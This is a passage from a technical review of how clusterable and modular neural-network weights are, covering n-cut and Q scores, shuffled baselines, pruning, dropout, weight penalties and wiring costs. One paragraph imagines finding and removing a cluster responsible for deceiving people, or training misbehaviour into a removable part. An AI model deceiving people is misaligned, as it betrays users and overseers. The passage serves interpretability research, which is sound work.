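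The crossing share ranges from 66 percent for ResNet-18 to 24 percent for Inception-V3. Inception-V3's shuffled copies score 24.5 percent, so its low share is little evidence that it learned to divide its work more cleanly. ResNet-50 scores 34.4 percent and its shuffled copies 34.9. Shuffling keeps the architecture and the distribution of weights in each layer but removes the arrangement produced by training, and it changes the n-cut of these two models by only 1 to 2 percent. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's low n-cut to its architecture, whose designers built parallel branches into each stage.

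Depth probably also affects the n-cut. The number in the name of a VGG or ResNet is its number of weight layers, and the n-cut falls roughly as that number rises. A deep network is a long chain in which most layers link only to their neighbours, so an algorithm can divide it into blocks of consecutive layers while cutting few links. For example, if a chain has 50 layers of equal width and all links between neighbouring layers have the same weight, dividing it into 12 blocks of four or five layers gives an n-cut of 2.7. This is lower than Inception-V3's, even though the weights have no structure. Shuffling the weights within each layer does not change the n-cut of such a split.

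The table also shows that statistical significance can be a very poor guide to the size of a difference. ResNet-34's n-cut is more than 30 standard deviations below that of its copies, even allowing for rounding, but less than 1 percent lower. ResNet-18's n-cut is only about two standard deviations below that of its copies, but 7 percent lower, the largest gap of the six. The p-value is the same for both. When CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, announced the paper, it described the ImageNet networks as "significantly more clusterable" than random networks with the same distribution of weights. This is correct in the statistical sense of "significantly", but none of the six is much more clusterable.

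These results cover only one network per architecture, so they don't show how much the gap would vary between training runs of the same model. They also don't show what plain training does at this scale, because the original developers chose the training settings. Later, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that modularity across clusters didn't benefit from clustering by weights or by gradients, which measure how the error responds to small changes in the weights.

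### The choice of twelve clusters

Filan and colleagues give no theoretical reason for 12 clusters, but they did repeat the test with other numbers. They trained ten pruned perceptrons in each setting and compared each with 320 copies. These are the results for digits without dropout, with the 12-cluster result from the main experiment (five networks, 50 copies) in the last row:

| Clusters | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Crossing share, trained | Crossing share, shuffled | Equal random split | Networks below all copies |
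|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 16.7% | 16.5% | 50.0% | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 50.0% | 51.1% | 75.0% | 7 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 65.1% | 67.3% | 85.7% | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 71.4% | 74.0% | 90.0% | 10 of 10 |
| 12 | 8.880 | 9.183 | 74.0% | 76.5% | 91.7% | 5 of 5 |

The effect disappears with two clusters. None of the 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its copies, regardless of dataset or dropout. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any number of clusters that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

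Two clusters probably fail to distinguish trained networks from shuffled copies because of the network's shape. Suppose all connections had equal weight and the algorithm cut the perceptron between its first and second hidden layers. The cut would sever 65,536 connections, and the two sides would have volumes of 466,944 and 332,800, for an n-cut of 0.34. Pruning every layer equally would not change this figure. Because it is so close to the measured 0.33, the algorithm is probably splitting the network into early and late layers. As in the deep chain, shuffling within layers can't affect such a split, so trained networks and copies score alike. The arrangement of the weights only begins to matter with more clusters, when the algorithm runs out of good places to cut between layers and has to divide the layers themselves.

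The crossing share of 17 percent in the first row is the lowest for any trained network in this section, but a low share does not necessarily mean that the clusters are natural parts of the network. *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a post from a 2022 training programme in AI alignment, illustrates this with a deck of cards. Two cards are linked if they share a suit or a face value, so each card has 12 links within its suit and three to cards of the same value in other suits. Dividing the deck into its four suits gives an n-cut of 0.8 (the post has 0.2, which is the crossing share), and dividing it by face value into 13 groups gives 10.4. Putting two suits in each of two piles gives 0.27, lower than either, although hardly anyone would call these piles the natural parts of a deck.

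A commenter on the post recommends dividing by the number of clusters. This helps, but the two piles still score better, with a crossing share of 13 percent against 20 percent for the suits. The suits rank first when the measure is distance from an equal random split, at 55 percentage points against 37 for the two piles and 12 for the face values. The two-cluster split of the perceptrons also beats the 12-cluster split by this measure, but the shuffled copies show that the two-cluster split reflects nothing the networks learned.

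*Identification of Natural Modularity* proposes another way to choose the number of parts, which is to accept *k* if exactly one division into *k* parts achieves the lowest n-cut. For the deck of cards, *k* = 4 passes because only the division into suits achieves the lowest n-cut of 0.8. *k* = 2 fails because three ways of pairing the suits tie for the lowest n-cut. The rule doesn't yet work for neural networks because their weights are real numbers, so exact ties rarely occur and almost every *k* would pass.

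### How clean a cut would have to be

Much of the interest in these measurements comes from AI safety. If the clusters in a network's weights also had separate functions, an engineer might find the cluster responsible for, say, deceiving people, set its weights to zero, and retrain the rest to restore any useful abilities lost in the process. The engineer would not need to know how the cluster works. It might even make sense to train a system to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour ended up in a part that engineers could remove.

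All this requires little edge weight between clusters. At a crossing share of 84 percent, deleting a cluster severs connections to the rest of the network that carry about ten times the edge weight inside the cluster. The two amounts are equal at a crossing share of one third, which with 12 clusters means an n-cut of 4. Even after a fall in n-cut from 11 to 8, a typical cluster has four times as much weight leading out of it as inside it. Of the trained networks in the first two tables, only Inception-V3 has an n-cut below 4, and so do its shuffled copies.

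An analogy with brains, though weak in one important respect, is one reason to expect cleaner divisions. Injuries to particular brain regions take away particular abilities, and both brains and artificial networks are products of many small local improvements, a process that often seems to yield modular systems. The analogy is weak because a long connection in a brain requires more resources and carries signals with more delay than a short one, which favours groups of neighbouring neurons that connect mostly to each other. In a fully connected layer, no connection is longer than any other, so plain training doesn't favour groups in this way. Evidence from individual neurons is also inconclusive. Researchers have found small groups of neurons in image classifiers that compute recognizable functions, but also single neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

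### The rescaling objection

A more basic problem is that the same function can have many different n-cuts. Doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights changes the graph but not the network's output. Any positive number works in place of 2, and each hidden neuron can have its own factor. A perceptron with 1,024 hidden neurons therefore has 1,024 factors that can vary independently without changing its output.

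The effect can be large. A network with three layers of four neurons, in which every link has weight 1, has no groups, and no split into two has an n-cut below 1. Suppose two of the middle neurons have their incoming weights doubled and their outgoing weights halved, and the other two have the reverse. The first pair is then strongly linked to the inputs and the second pair to the outputs. If each pair is clustered with the layer it is strongly linked to, each cluster has a volume of 40, of which 8 leads out, so the n-cut is 0.4 and the crossing share is 20 percent. With a factor of 3 instead of 2, the crossing share is 10 percent.

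The rescaled network has the scores of a clearly divided network, although it computes exactly what it did when it had no groups. Comparing it with shuffled copies would not reveal the problem, because shuffling scatters the strong links. Nearly all the copies would have a higher n-cut, so the rescaled network would seem to have relative as well as absolute clusterability.

Filan and colleagues raise this objection about a penalty they designed to make networks more clusterable. Training could easily reduce the penalty by rescaling neurons, without making the network more modular. After each training step they therefore rescaled every hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2. They describe this correction only for the experiments with the penalty. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for a low n-cut, so it is unlikely to produce anything as extreme as the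 example. But it doesn't fix the scales, and differences in scale could explain some of the small gaps between trained networks and their copies. They could also distort comparisons between training methods. A penalty on squared weights, for instance, pushes each neuron towards a balance between its incoming and outgoing weights, which training without that penalty does not do.

For convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues removed one arbitrary scale in all their measurements. Many such networks use batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's values and then multiplies them by a learned factor. Because of the standardizing, the overall size of a channel's incoming weights doesn't affect the output. Before building the graph, the team divided these weights by the channel's standard deviation and multiplied them by the learned factor, so that the edges reflect the weights in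 effect. A researcher could still double the learned factor and halve the channel's outgoing weights, so the ReLU problem remains.

Fixing every neuron's scale before clustering would make the score reproducible, but the scale would be a convention, and a different one would give a different n-cut. Measuring how much neurons affect each other would avoid this choice. One could replace a neuron's activation with values it takes on other inputs and record how much the neurons after it change. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones would not change this measure, because the later neurons would receive the same signal. A neuron whose bias keeps it permanently at zero would correctly count as having no influence. However, this measure requires data and many runs of the network.

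## How pruning, dropout and the training task change clusterability

Without special training settings, perceptrons had only slightly lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies. The gaps grew when Filan and colleagues added pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, and dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. They also tried the two standard penalties on large weights, L1 on absolute values and L2 on squares. Each row of the table gives the average n-cut for five networks, each split into 12 clusters, with the average for their shuffled copies in brackets.

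| Network and data | Method | n-cut before pruning | n-cut after pruning | Pruned networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | None | 10.02 (10.17) | 8.88 (9.18) | 5 of 5 |
| | Dropout | 9.97 (10.30) | 8.35 (9.25) | 5 of 5 |
| | L1 | 9.06 (6.50) | 10.06 (2.72) | 0 of 5 |
| | L2 | 9.64 (9.39) | 8.34 (8.60) | 3 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | None | 10.69 (10.67) | 10.46 (10.03) | 0 of 5 |
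| | Dropout | 10.69 (10.70) | 10.27 (10.07) | 0 of 5 |
| | L1 | 10.31 (5.30) | 9.31 (3.05) | 0 of 5 |
| | L2 | 8.05 (10.25) | 10.75 (9.76) | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | None | 8.19 (3.82) | 8.13 (3.60) | 0 of 5 |
| | Dropout | 8.84 (8.28) | 6.34 (7.98) | 5 of 5 |
| | L1 | 5.29 (2.07) | 4.70 (0.74) | 0 of 5 |
| | L2 | 8.55 (2.10) | 8.70 (1.73) | 0 of 5 |
| | Dropout and L2 | 8.36 (8.25) | 6.14 (7.99) | 4 of 5 |

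### Pruning

The perceptrons trained for 20 passes through the data, then for another 20 while pruning raised the share of zero weights from 50 to 90 percent. Filan and colleagues included pruning because pressure to limit connections may be what makes biological networks modular. The pruned networks still classified 98 percent of the test digits correctly. Their n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.88, and their crossing share fell from 84 to 74 percent.

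Most of this drop comes from sparsity alone, since the n-cut of the equally sparse shuffled copies fell from 10.17 to 9.18, about six-sevenths as much. The gap between the networks and their copies roughly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.30, but was still only about 3 percent of the n-cut.

The pruned networks also had twice as much training, which could explain part of the wider gap. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, separated the two effects in DeiT-III, a much larger image classifier, and found that pruning itself widened the gap in that model. DeiT-III is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. Zhang clustered the weights of the small perceptron in each of its blocks. The original model's n-cut was 0.27 below that of its shuffled copies, and further training without pruning left this gap unchanged. Pruning 70 percent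 of the weights, followed by the same further training, raised it to 0.54. At 90 percent the gap was 1.03, although accuracy had dropped from 84 to 62 percent.

The pruned models had more modular weights, but their decisions were not simpler. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for a small set of activations that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class with all the others replaced by averages. These sets contained 15.0 percent of the activations in the original model and between 15.6 and 15.9 percent in the pruned models. The sets also overlapped at least as much in the pruned models as in the original.

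*Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) reports that pruning also raised Q in networks that classify chest X-rays. This is weaker evidence, because randomly removing links from a random graph also raises its maximum Q.

### Dropout

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* found that dropout made pruned perceptrons more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies. The gap roughly tripled, from 0.30 to 0.90 in networks trained on digits and from 0.35 to 1.02 in networks trained on pictures of clothing. The paper explains why one might expect the opposite. Dropout makes any particular input unreliable, so a neuron should spread its weight over many inputs, which would blur any groups.

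The 2020 experiments, which used four clusters, included a harder test on CIFAR-10 photographs, shrunk and converted to greyscale. Without dropout, only one of ten pruned perceptrons had a lower n-cut than all its copies, and five had a higher n-cut than all theirs. With dropout, nine of ten had a lower n-cut than all their copies.

A second kind of shuffle rearranges only the non-zero weights in each layer. This changes how strong each link is but keeps the wiring, meaning which neurons are still linked after pruning. If these copies score worse than the trained network, the weight values must contribute to its clusterability. If they score better than fully shuffled copies, the wiring contributes as well. The averages below come from published results, with ten pruned perceptrons per row.

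| Data and training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, non-zero weights shuffled | n-cut, all weights shuffled | Gap due to values | Gap due to wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no dropout | 2.000 | 2.068 | 2.042 | 0.068 | −0.026 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.841 | 1.905 | 2.037 | 0.064 | 0.132 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no dropout | 1.880 | 1.943 | 1.993 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.727 | 1.794 | 2.015 | 0.067 | 0.221 |

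The weight values contribute almost the same amount in every row, so nearly all of dropout's extra effect comes from which neurons are connected. This fits how pruning works. Before pruning, when almost no weights were zero, dropout had already lowered the n-cut relative to shuffled copies. Pruning then removed the smallest weights, which turned a pattern in weight sizes into a pattern of connections.

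Without dropout, wiring matters less. In nine of the ten networks trained on digits without it, the wiring was slightly less clusterable than random wiring. This qualifies the paper's conclusion, based on a few representative networks, that pruning removes the right weights to promote clusterability. In Zhang's vision transformer, however, wiring accounted for most of what pruning added. At 70 percent sparsity, the clusterability gap was 0.54 against full shuffles and 0.33 against shuffles that kept the pruning pattern.

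Lange and colleagues also predicted that dropout would reduce modularity, and they were wrong too. Their Q is based on how similarly neurons function. Dropout at rates of up to 70 percent raised Q more than L1 or L2 penalties did, especially in the first hidden layer and for measures based on how neurons respond to inputs. The number of communities hardly changed, so the increase came from a sharper contrast between them. They conclude that dropout makes neurons redundant, with some becoming near-duplicates, perhaps so that when one is off, another can supply much the same information. They think this redundancy has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense.

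Duplication could also explain the results for n-cut. Suppose each neuron of a small random network becomes four identical neurons, each linked to all the duplicates of the original's neighbours. If duplicates stay together, the best grouping of the small network has the same Q in the large one, because every group keeps its share of the links. The best Q of a random graph is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of links per point. Each neuron now has four times as many links, so shuffling the large network would roughly halve its best Q. The network would therefore seem much more modular than chance without any division of labour. Neither study checked whether the clusters in the weights consist of near-duplicates, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

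### L1 and L2 penalties

After L1 training and pruning, the perceptrons had an n-cut of 10.06, compared with 2.72 for their shuffled copies. The trained networks are about as hard to divide as perceptrons that had no special training, so the copies are the unusual ones. As with the plain VGG networks, this is probably because a few neurons hold most of the edge weight until shuffling scatters it. If so, we can learn little from the comparison about whether the trained networks have parts.

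L2 had a milder effect. Before pruning, the perceptrons' n-cut was slightly higher than that of their copies, and after pruning it was slightly lower. But L2 also occasionally produced perceptrons with an n-cut close to zero, which Filan and colleagues traced to small groups of neurons almost disconnected from the rest of the network.

Such groups can distort the score badly, because n-cut divides the weight leaving each cluster by that cluster's own volume, however small the volume is. Two neurons joined by a link of weight 0.01, with only 0.0001 of edge weight leading elsewhere, contribute 0.0001/0.0201, or about 0.005, to the n-cut. If a network has eleven such pairs, the algorithm can make each pair a cluster and put all the other neurons in a twelfth. The n-cut is then about 0.05 and the crossing share is below half a percent, even though nearly all of the network is in one undivided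 piece. L2 can easily create these remnants, since it shrinks unneeded weights without setting them to zero.

Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. This is reasonable because the low scores did not describe most of the network, but it means the L2 averages leave out some runs. Milder cases may remain in the averages. Before pruning, the small convolutional networks trained with L2 had an n-cut of 8.05, far below the 10.25 of their copies. After pruning, their n-cut was 10.75, well above that of their copies. Pruning removes the weakest links first, and neurons left without links drop out of the graph. This would remove weakly linked remnants, but groups with strong internal links should have survived.

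### Convolutional networks

Pruning and dropout did little to make the small convolutional networks more clusterable. Pruning lowered their n-cut slightly but lowered their copies' n-cut more. None of the 40 pruned networks, across four training methods and two datasets, had a lower n-cut than all of its copies.

The VGG networks became more clusterable than their shuffled copies only with both dropout and pruning. Dropout alone raised their n-cut from 8.19 to 8.84, making them less clusterable in absolute terms. It also raised the n-cut of the shuffled copies from 3.82 to 8.28, probably because it spread the edge weight more evenly over the channels. Pruning after dropout then lowered the networks' n-cut to 6.34, against 7.98 for the copies. This 20 percent gap is about twice the one that dropout and pruning produced in perceptrons trained on digits or clothing. The crossing share was 53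 percent, compared with 66 percent for the copies, so slightly more edge weight still led out of the clusters than stayed inside them.

### Learning and memorization

Filan and colleagues tested whether the way training updates the weights produces clusters regardless of the data. They trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, and the networks never did better than guessing. Before pruning, their n-cut averaged 10.29, within the range for untrained networks. After pruning, it averaged 9.34, compared with 9.33 for shuffled copies, and none of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of its copies. Training for 1,000 passes instead of 20 gave the same result. The 2020 experiments were slightly less clear, because after the longer training, one of ten networks trained without dropout and three of ten trained with it had lower n-cuts than all of their copies.

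The result changed when the networks could memorize the labels. They trained on only 3,000 random images, always in the same order, for 100 passes before pruning and 100 during it. All ten perceptrons without dropout memorized every label. Their n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for their copies, and each network had a lower n-cut than all of its copies. With dropout, average accuracy on the training images was only 21 percent, the n-cut gap between networks and copies shrank from 0.41 to 0.16, and six of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of their copies. Dropout evidently doesn't increase clusterability when it prevents learning.

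Filan and colleagues conclude that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorization. Random images with random labels have no subtasks for different parts of a network to handle, yet networks that memorized them show a larger gap than networks trained on digits (0.30) or clothing (0.35). The training schedules differed, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, a gap of this kind is not evidence that a network has divided its task into parts.

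### Tasks with separate parts

To test whether such a division adds anything, Filan and colleagues built pairs of tasks that differ in how much separate processing they need. In the "halves" data, each image contains two digits side by side, squeezed to half their width. In the "same" version, both digits belong to the same class and the network has to identify that class, so it needs only one half of the image. In the "different" version, the network has to add the two digits and give the last digit of the sum. It could use some neurons for the left half and others for the right, then combine their results. The version with clothing images uses class numbers in place of the digits.

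For small convolutional networks, which process every position in an image the same way, the team instead put the two images in separate input channels and called the result "stack" data. The table shows how far the average n-cut lies below that of the shuffled copies; a negative number means it lies above.

| Data | Same, before pruning | Different, before pruning | Same, after pruning | Different, after pruning |
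|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves, digits | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Halves, clothing | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Stack, digits | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.38 | −0.21 |
| Stack, clothing | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.22 | 0.04 |

The "different" version gives the more modular result in all eight comparisons, though often by very little. On the stack data before pruning, only four of the ten networks trained on "different" images had a lower n-cut than all of their copies, and after pruning none did. The comparison is also confounded, because adding two digits is harder than recognizing one, and difficulty alone might change the weights. On the halves data, the perceptrons got 99 percent of "same" digit images right but only 93 percent of "different" ones.

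In another task, which used no images, the network had to compute 512 polynomials from two random numbers, x and y. Each polynomial is a sum of some of nine terms, such as x, xy² or x²y², so a network could compute each term once and share it among the outputs. After pruning, without dropout, the n-cut was 8.01, which is 1.29 lower than the 9.30 for the copies. However, there was no comparable task without shared terms, and many of the outputs resemble each other, which could itself produce groups of neurons with similar weights.

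The effect of L1 also depended on the task. On polynomials, perceptrons with L1 and pruning had an n-cut of 6.67, against 8.47 for their copies, whereas on images the copies scored far lower than the networks. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, found a clearer benefit from L1 in perceptrons that learned five arithmetic rules at once, such as a + b and a². They removed or perturbed single weights and scored how far each weight's influence was concentrated on one rule, without using a graph. In the last set of weights between hidden layers, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty, while the first layer stayed much less specialized. L2 had a weaker effect in the deeper layers. Since each rule had its own outputs, the design may have encouraged specialization near the end of the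 network.

Shi and colleagues also found groups of weights in a tiny transformer that mainly served particular rules, so this kind of specialization isn't limited to perceptrons. But a general pressure towards fewer connections may not be the best way to get modules. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) found that small networks that steer an agent through a grid were less modular when trained with a sparsity penalty alone than with one that also penalized long connections more heavily.

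Filan and colleagues had started from a different hypothesis, that separate regions of a network handle separate types of input. If so, a network trained on a mixture of two datasets should have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either one alone. They mixed digits with LINES, a dataset of images of vertical lines labeled by the number of lines. Pruned perceptrons had an n-cut of 8.88 on digits, 7.36 on LINES and 7.96 on the mixture. When digits and lines had separate labels, the mixture's n-cut was 8.26. Both mixture values fall between those for digits and LINES alone, contrary to the hypothesis.

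The results of the 2020 experiments had been more mixed. With four clusters, the n-cut was 2.00 for digits, 2.06 for grey CIFAR-10 photographs, and 1.82 for a mixture of the two. When digits and photographs had separate labels, it fell to 1.59, as the hypothesis predicts. Filan and colleagues thought at the time that this pair might be more representative of natural data than the artificial lines. The published mixture results also lack shuffled copies, so they cover only absolute clusterability. They neither support nor refute the hypothesis.

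Almost any kind of learning seems able to make a perceptron slightly more clusterable than its shuffled copies, and tasks that require separate processing probably add to this effect. The halves data give the most direct estimate of that addition, a difference of 0.06 to 0.61 in an n-cut of about 9 after pruning. Dropout has a larger effect, but it may come from duplicate neurons, which would be of little help in finding parts with different functions. Merging near-duplicate neurons before clustering would test this, since it should remove most of the effect if duplication is the cause.

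## Networks that become modular under wiring costs or noise

Ordinary training separated clusters only slightly, even on tasks that call for separate processing. One likely reason is that training does not reward separation. If an entangled network solves a task as well as a modular one, and there are far more ways to be entangled, training will usually produce an entangled network. Several researchers have therefore added pressures against entanglement, without specifying which parts should appear.

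### Evolution with changing goals or costly connections

The best-known early experiments used simulated evolution. A program starts with random networks, copies the most successful ones with small random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. Kashtan and Alon (2005) found that networks evolved under a fixed goal were not modular, but modular ones appeared when the goal kept changing between different combinations of the same sub-goals.

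One task in this line of work uses a retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns in each half count as objects. The network's goal switches between reporting whether both halves contain an object and reporting whether at least one does. A network with separate left and right detectors can switch goals by changing only how it combines their outputs, while a network that mixes the two halves needs many changes at once. Modular networks therefore adapt faster each time the goal changes. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later described this process with a model simple enough to solve with equations, in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*.

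It is unclear how many natural environments change in this way, or fast enough. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a simpler explanation, that networks become modular because building and maintaining connections takes resources. They evolved networks with at most 14 hidden neurons on the retina task, and the goal was always to find objects on both sides. In half of the runs, selection also favoured a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

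| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which the best two-way split separates left from right inputs | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations needed to switch from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations needed to switch from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Changing goals at their most effective rate produced about as much modularity as the connection cost did, and the two together produced more.

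To explain the result, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of wiring cost and Q. They found networks that performed perfectly at both high and low Q, so performance alone does not favour modularity. But the perfect networks with the lowest wiring costs were all highly modular. This makes sense because the task needs no links between left and right until the last step, and selecting for lower wiring cost removes links that the task doesn't need.

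Part of the rise in Q is probably unrelated to the task. The wiring cost also reduced the number of connections, which tends to raise Q by itself, and Clune and colleagues found that random networks with low wiring cost had a higher Q regardless of performance. The cost also raised Q, though less, when the task was to report whether any four pixels were on, which cannot be split into left and right. The separation of left from right inputs is better evidence that the modules reflect the task. If the eight inputs fell into two groups at random, this split would appear about once in 128 tries. The effect on Q doesn't depend on the layout of the retina, since Q still reached 0.35 when the inputs had random positions.

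Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that networks evolved a hierarchy of modules only with a connection cost, even when the task was hierarchical. But biological networks may become modular without connection costs or changing goals. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, propose that modules arise when one set of genes has to produce a new pattern of activity while preserving the old ones.

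### Giving neurons a position

Most practical networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights a little at a time, and their neurons have no positions. If someone reorders the neurons of a layer and moves their weights with them, neither the error nor an L1 or L2 penalty changes. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, spreads the neurons of each layer along a line, stacks the layers, and minimizes

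training error + λ × sum over connections of (length × absolute weight)

A connection's length is its sideways distance multiplied by a constant A, plus a fixed distance between layers. Setting A = 0 gives an ordinary L1 penalty. In the experiments with formulas, a connection straight to the next layer had a length of 0.1 and one across the full width had a length of 2.1, so the penalty on the same weight was 21 times as large for the longer connection.

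Gradient descent can weaken a long connection but can't move a neuron. A useful neuron on the wrong side of its layer would keep its long connections, because weakening them would raise the error. Every 200 steps, the method takes the most strongly connected neurons in each layer and swaps each with whichever neuron in the same layer lowers the total wiring cost most. The neurons keep their weights, so a swap changes neither the network's function nor its graph, and n-cut and Q initially stay the same. Once related neurons are close together, however, further training penalizes links within their group less than links to other groups.

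One network was trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ from four inputs. It split into two subnetworks, each using only the two inputs it needed. On another pair of formulas, L1 alone produced a sparse network without clear modules, whereas the full method produced two parallel modules. This fits Soligo and colleagues' result for penalties on long connections. The loss in performance was usually small. The error on the first pair of formulas rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent. On two other sets of formulas, the error rose about eightfold and elevenfold, though from very low levels.

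The evidence for modules in *Seeing is Believing* is mostly visual. Liu and colleagues draw connections as lines whose thickness depends on the weight, so weak links between modules can be invisible. They also tested one network by removing parts of it. The network had learned addition modulo 59, which is like addition on a clock with 59 hours, and had three separate branches. Removing one branch cut accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent, depending on the branch. Each branch more likely supplies evidence that the others lack than acts as a voter in a majority vote, as Liu and colleagues suggest, because two voters who agree would still win without the third. Under either interpretation, all three branches work on the same sum, so clear separation in the wiring doesn't imply that modules do different tasks.

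### Recurrent networks in space

In a recurrent network, the hidden neurons also send signals to each other, so activity at one moment affects activity at the next. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) placed 400 hidden neurons on a square grid and applied brain-inspired modular training to 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. About 100 neurons remained important. The researchers grouped these neurons by how much their activity varied in each task, then checked whether each group's members were close together on the grid. They compared the result with 10,000 random rearrangements of the neurons.

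With the distance penalty, groups were far more compact than in the rearrangements. With L1 or no penalty they were not, which was inevitable because a neuron's position affects training only when distance is penalized. The test is good evidence that neurons with similar functions gathered in the same place. Unlike n-cut and Q, it doesn't measure whether links are stronger within groups than between them.

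Achterberg and colleagues (2023) added another factor to the penalty in their spatially embedded recurrent networks:

sum over connections of (absolute weight × distance × communicability)

Communicability measures how easily signals can travel between two neurons along all direct and indirect routes, with longer routes counting less. A connection is therefore penalized more if it is long or joins neurons that already communicate well. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes the intended result as a network with short wiring that still lets signals spread efficiently.

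Achterberg and colleagues found higher modularity in these networks than in networks with only an L1 penalty. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 1,000 networks of each kind on a small memory task. It also trained 100 of each kind with spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses, to recognize spoken digits. All the networks had 100 hidden neurons. Q rose during training with either penalty and ended higher with the spatial one in both experiments.

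A high Q is hard to interpret in such networks, because short connections can produce it without any modules. In Sheeran and colleagues' experiments, the neurons are on a 5 × 5 × 4 grid. If each neuron were linked only to its nearest neighbours, with equal strength, there would be no natural boundaries within the grid. Yet cutting it into eight blocks would leave 170 of its 235 links inside blocks, giving a Q of 0.59. Shuffling the links would lower the best Q to roughly 0.45, so the usual baseline would not reveal the problem. A fairer baseline would also preserve link lengths and randomize only which neurons the links join.

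Some evidence suggests that distance costs can produce smooth maps of this kind. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) trained spiking networks whose neurons could move, with signals taking longer to reach distant neurons. Q kept rising as a distance-weighted penalty grew, but it peaked earlier under an unweighted penalty. At the strongest unweighted penalty, the networks no longer needed their recurrent connections. Inputs for similar sound frequencies connected to neurons in similar places, but under stronger penalties these places tended to line up along a curve, which looks more like a continuous map of pitch than a set of separate parts.

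Spatial constraints may also reduce performance, though not always because of the distance cost. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 100 neurons, each standing for a region of the brain's left hemisphere, on a working-memory task. Unconstrained networks reached 92 percent accuracy, and networks laid out like the brain reached 76 percent. But restricting where signals could enter and leave the network, without adding a spatial cost, lowered accuracy to 74 percent, so this restriction accounts for most of the loss.

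*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports higher modularity in recurrent networks that, like brains, keep excitatory and inhibitory neurons separate. In a two-choice task, these networks formed groups of neurons that excited their own members and inhibited other groups. Most of the graphs described so far omit the signs of weights, so this inhibition would count as a connection holding the groups together.

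### Noise that grows with activity

Real neurons are also noisy, and their noise grows with their firing rate. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete added noise to artificial neurons during training. The noise has variance σ²|h|^α, where h is the neuron's activation. With α = 0, the variance is constant. With α = 1, it is proportional to |h|, as in a Poisson process. With α = 2, the standard deviation is proportional to |h|.

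The main task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a random nonlinear function of one input. The network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons each and starts fully connected. A modular solution has four separate channels, but many more solutions mix the inputs in early layers and undo the mixing later.

Qian and colleagues count the channels in a layer by comparing the incoming weights of every two neurons, ignoring signs. The similarity is 1 if two neurons draw on the previous layer in the same proportions and 0 if they share no inputs. These similarities are the edge weights of a graph. When the eigenvalues of its normalized Laplacian are sorted from smallest to largest, the number before the largest jump is the number of channels. If the layer's 32 neurons form four groups, with identical inputs within each group and no shared inputs between groups, four eigenvalues are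 0 and 28 are 1, so the jump comes after the fourth. If all the neurons have the same inputs, one eigenvalue is 0 and 31 are 1, so the jump comes after the first.

The method partly avoids the rescaling problem, because doubling all of a neuron's incoming weights doesn't change these similarities. Rescaling neurons in the previous layer can still change them.

Networks formed four channels with α = 1 and α = 2, but not with α = 0. Stronger noise sharpened the channels but increased test error in small networks.

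### From noise to a penalty

A connection of weight w multiplies the noise passing through it by w, and so multiplies the variance by w². In a network with one hidden layer, the noise therefore adds an expected squared error of

σ² × sum over connections of (weight² × |activation of the sending neuron|^α)

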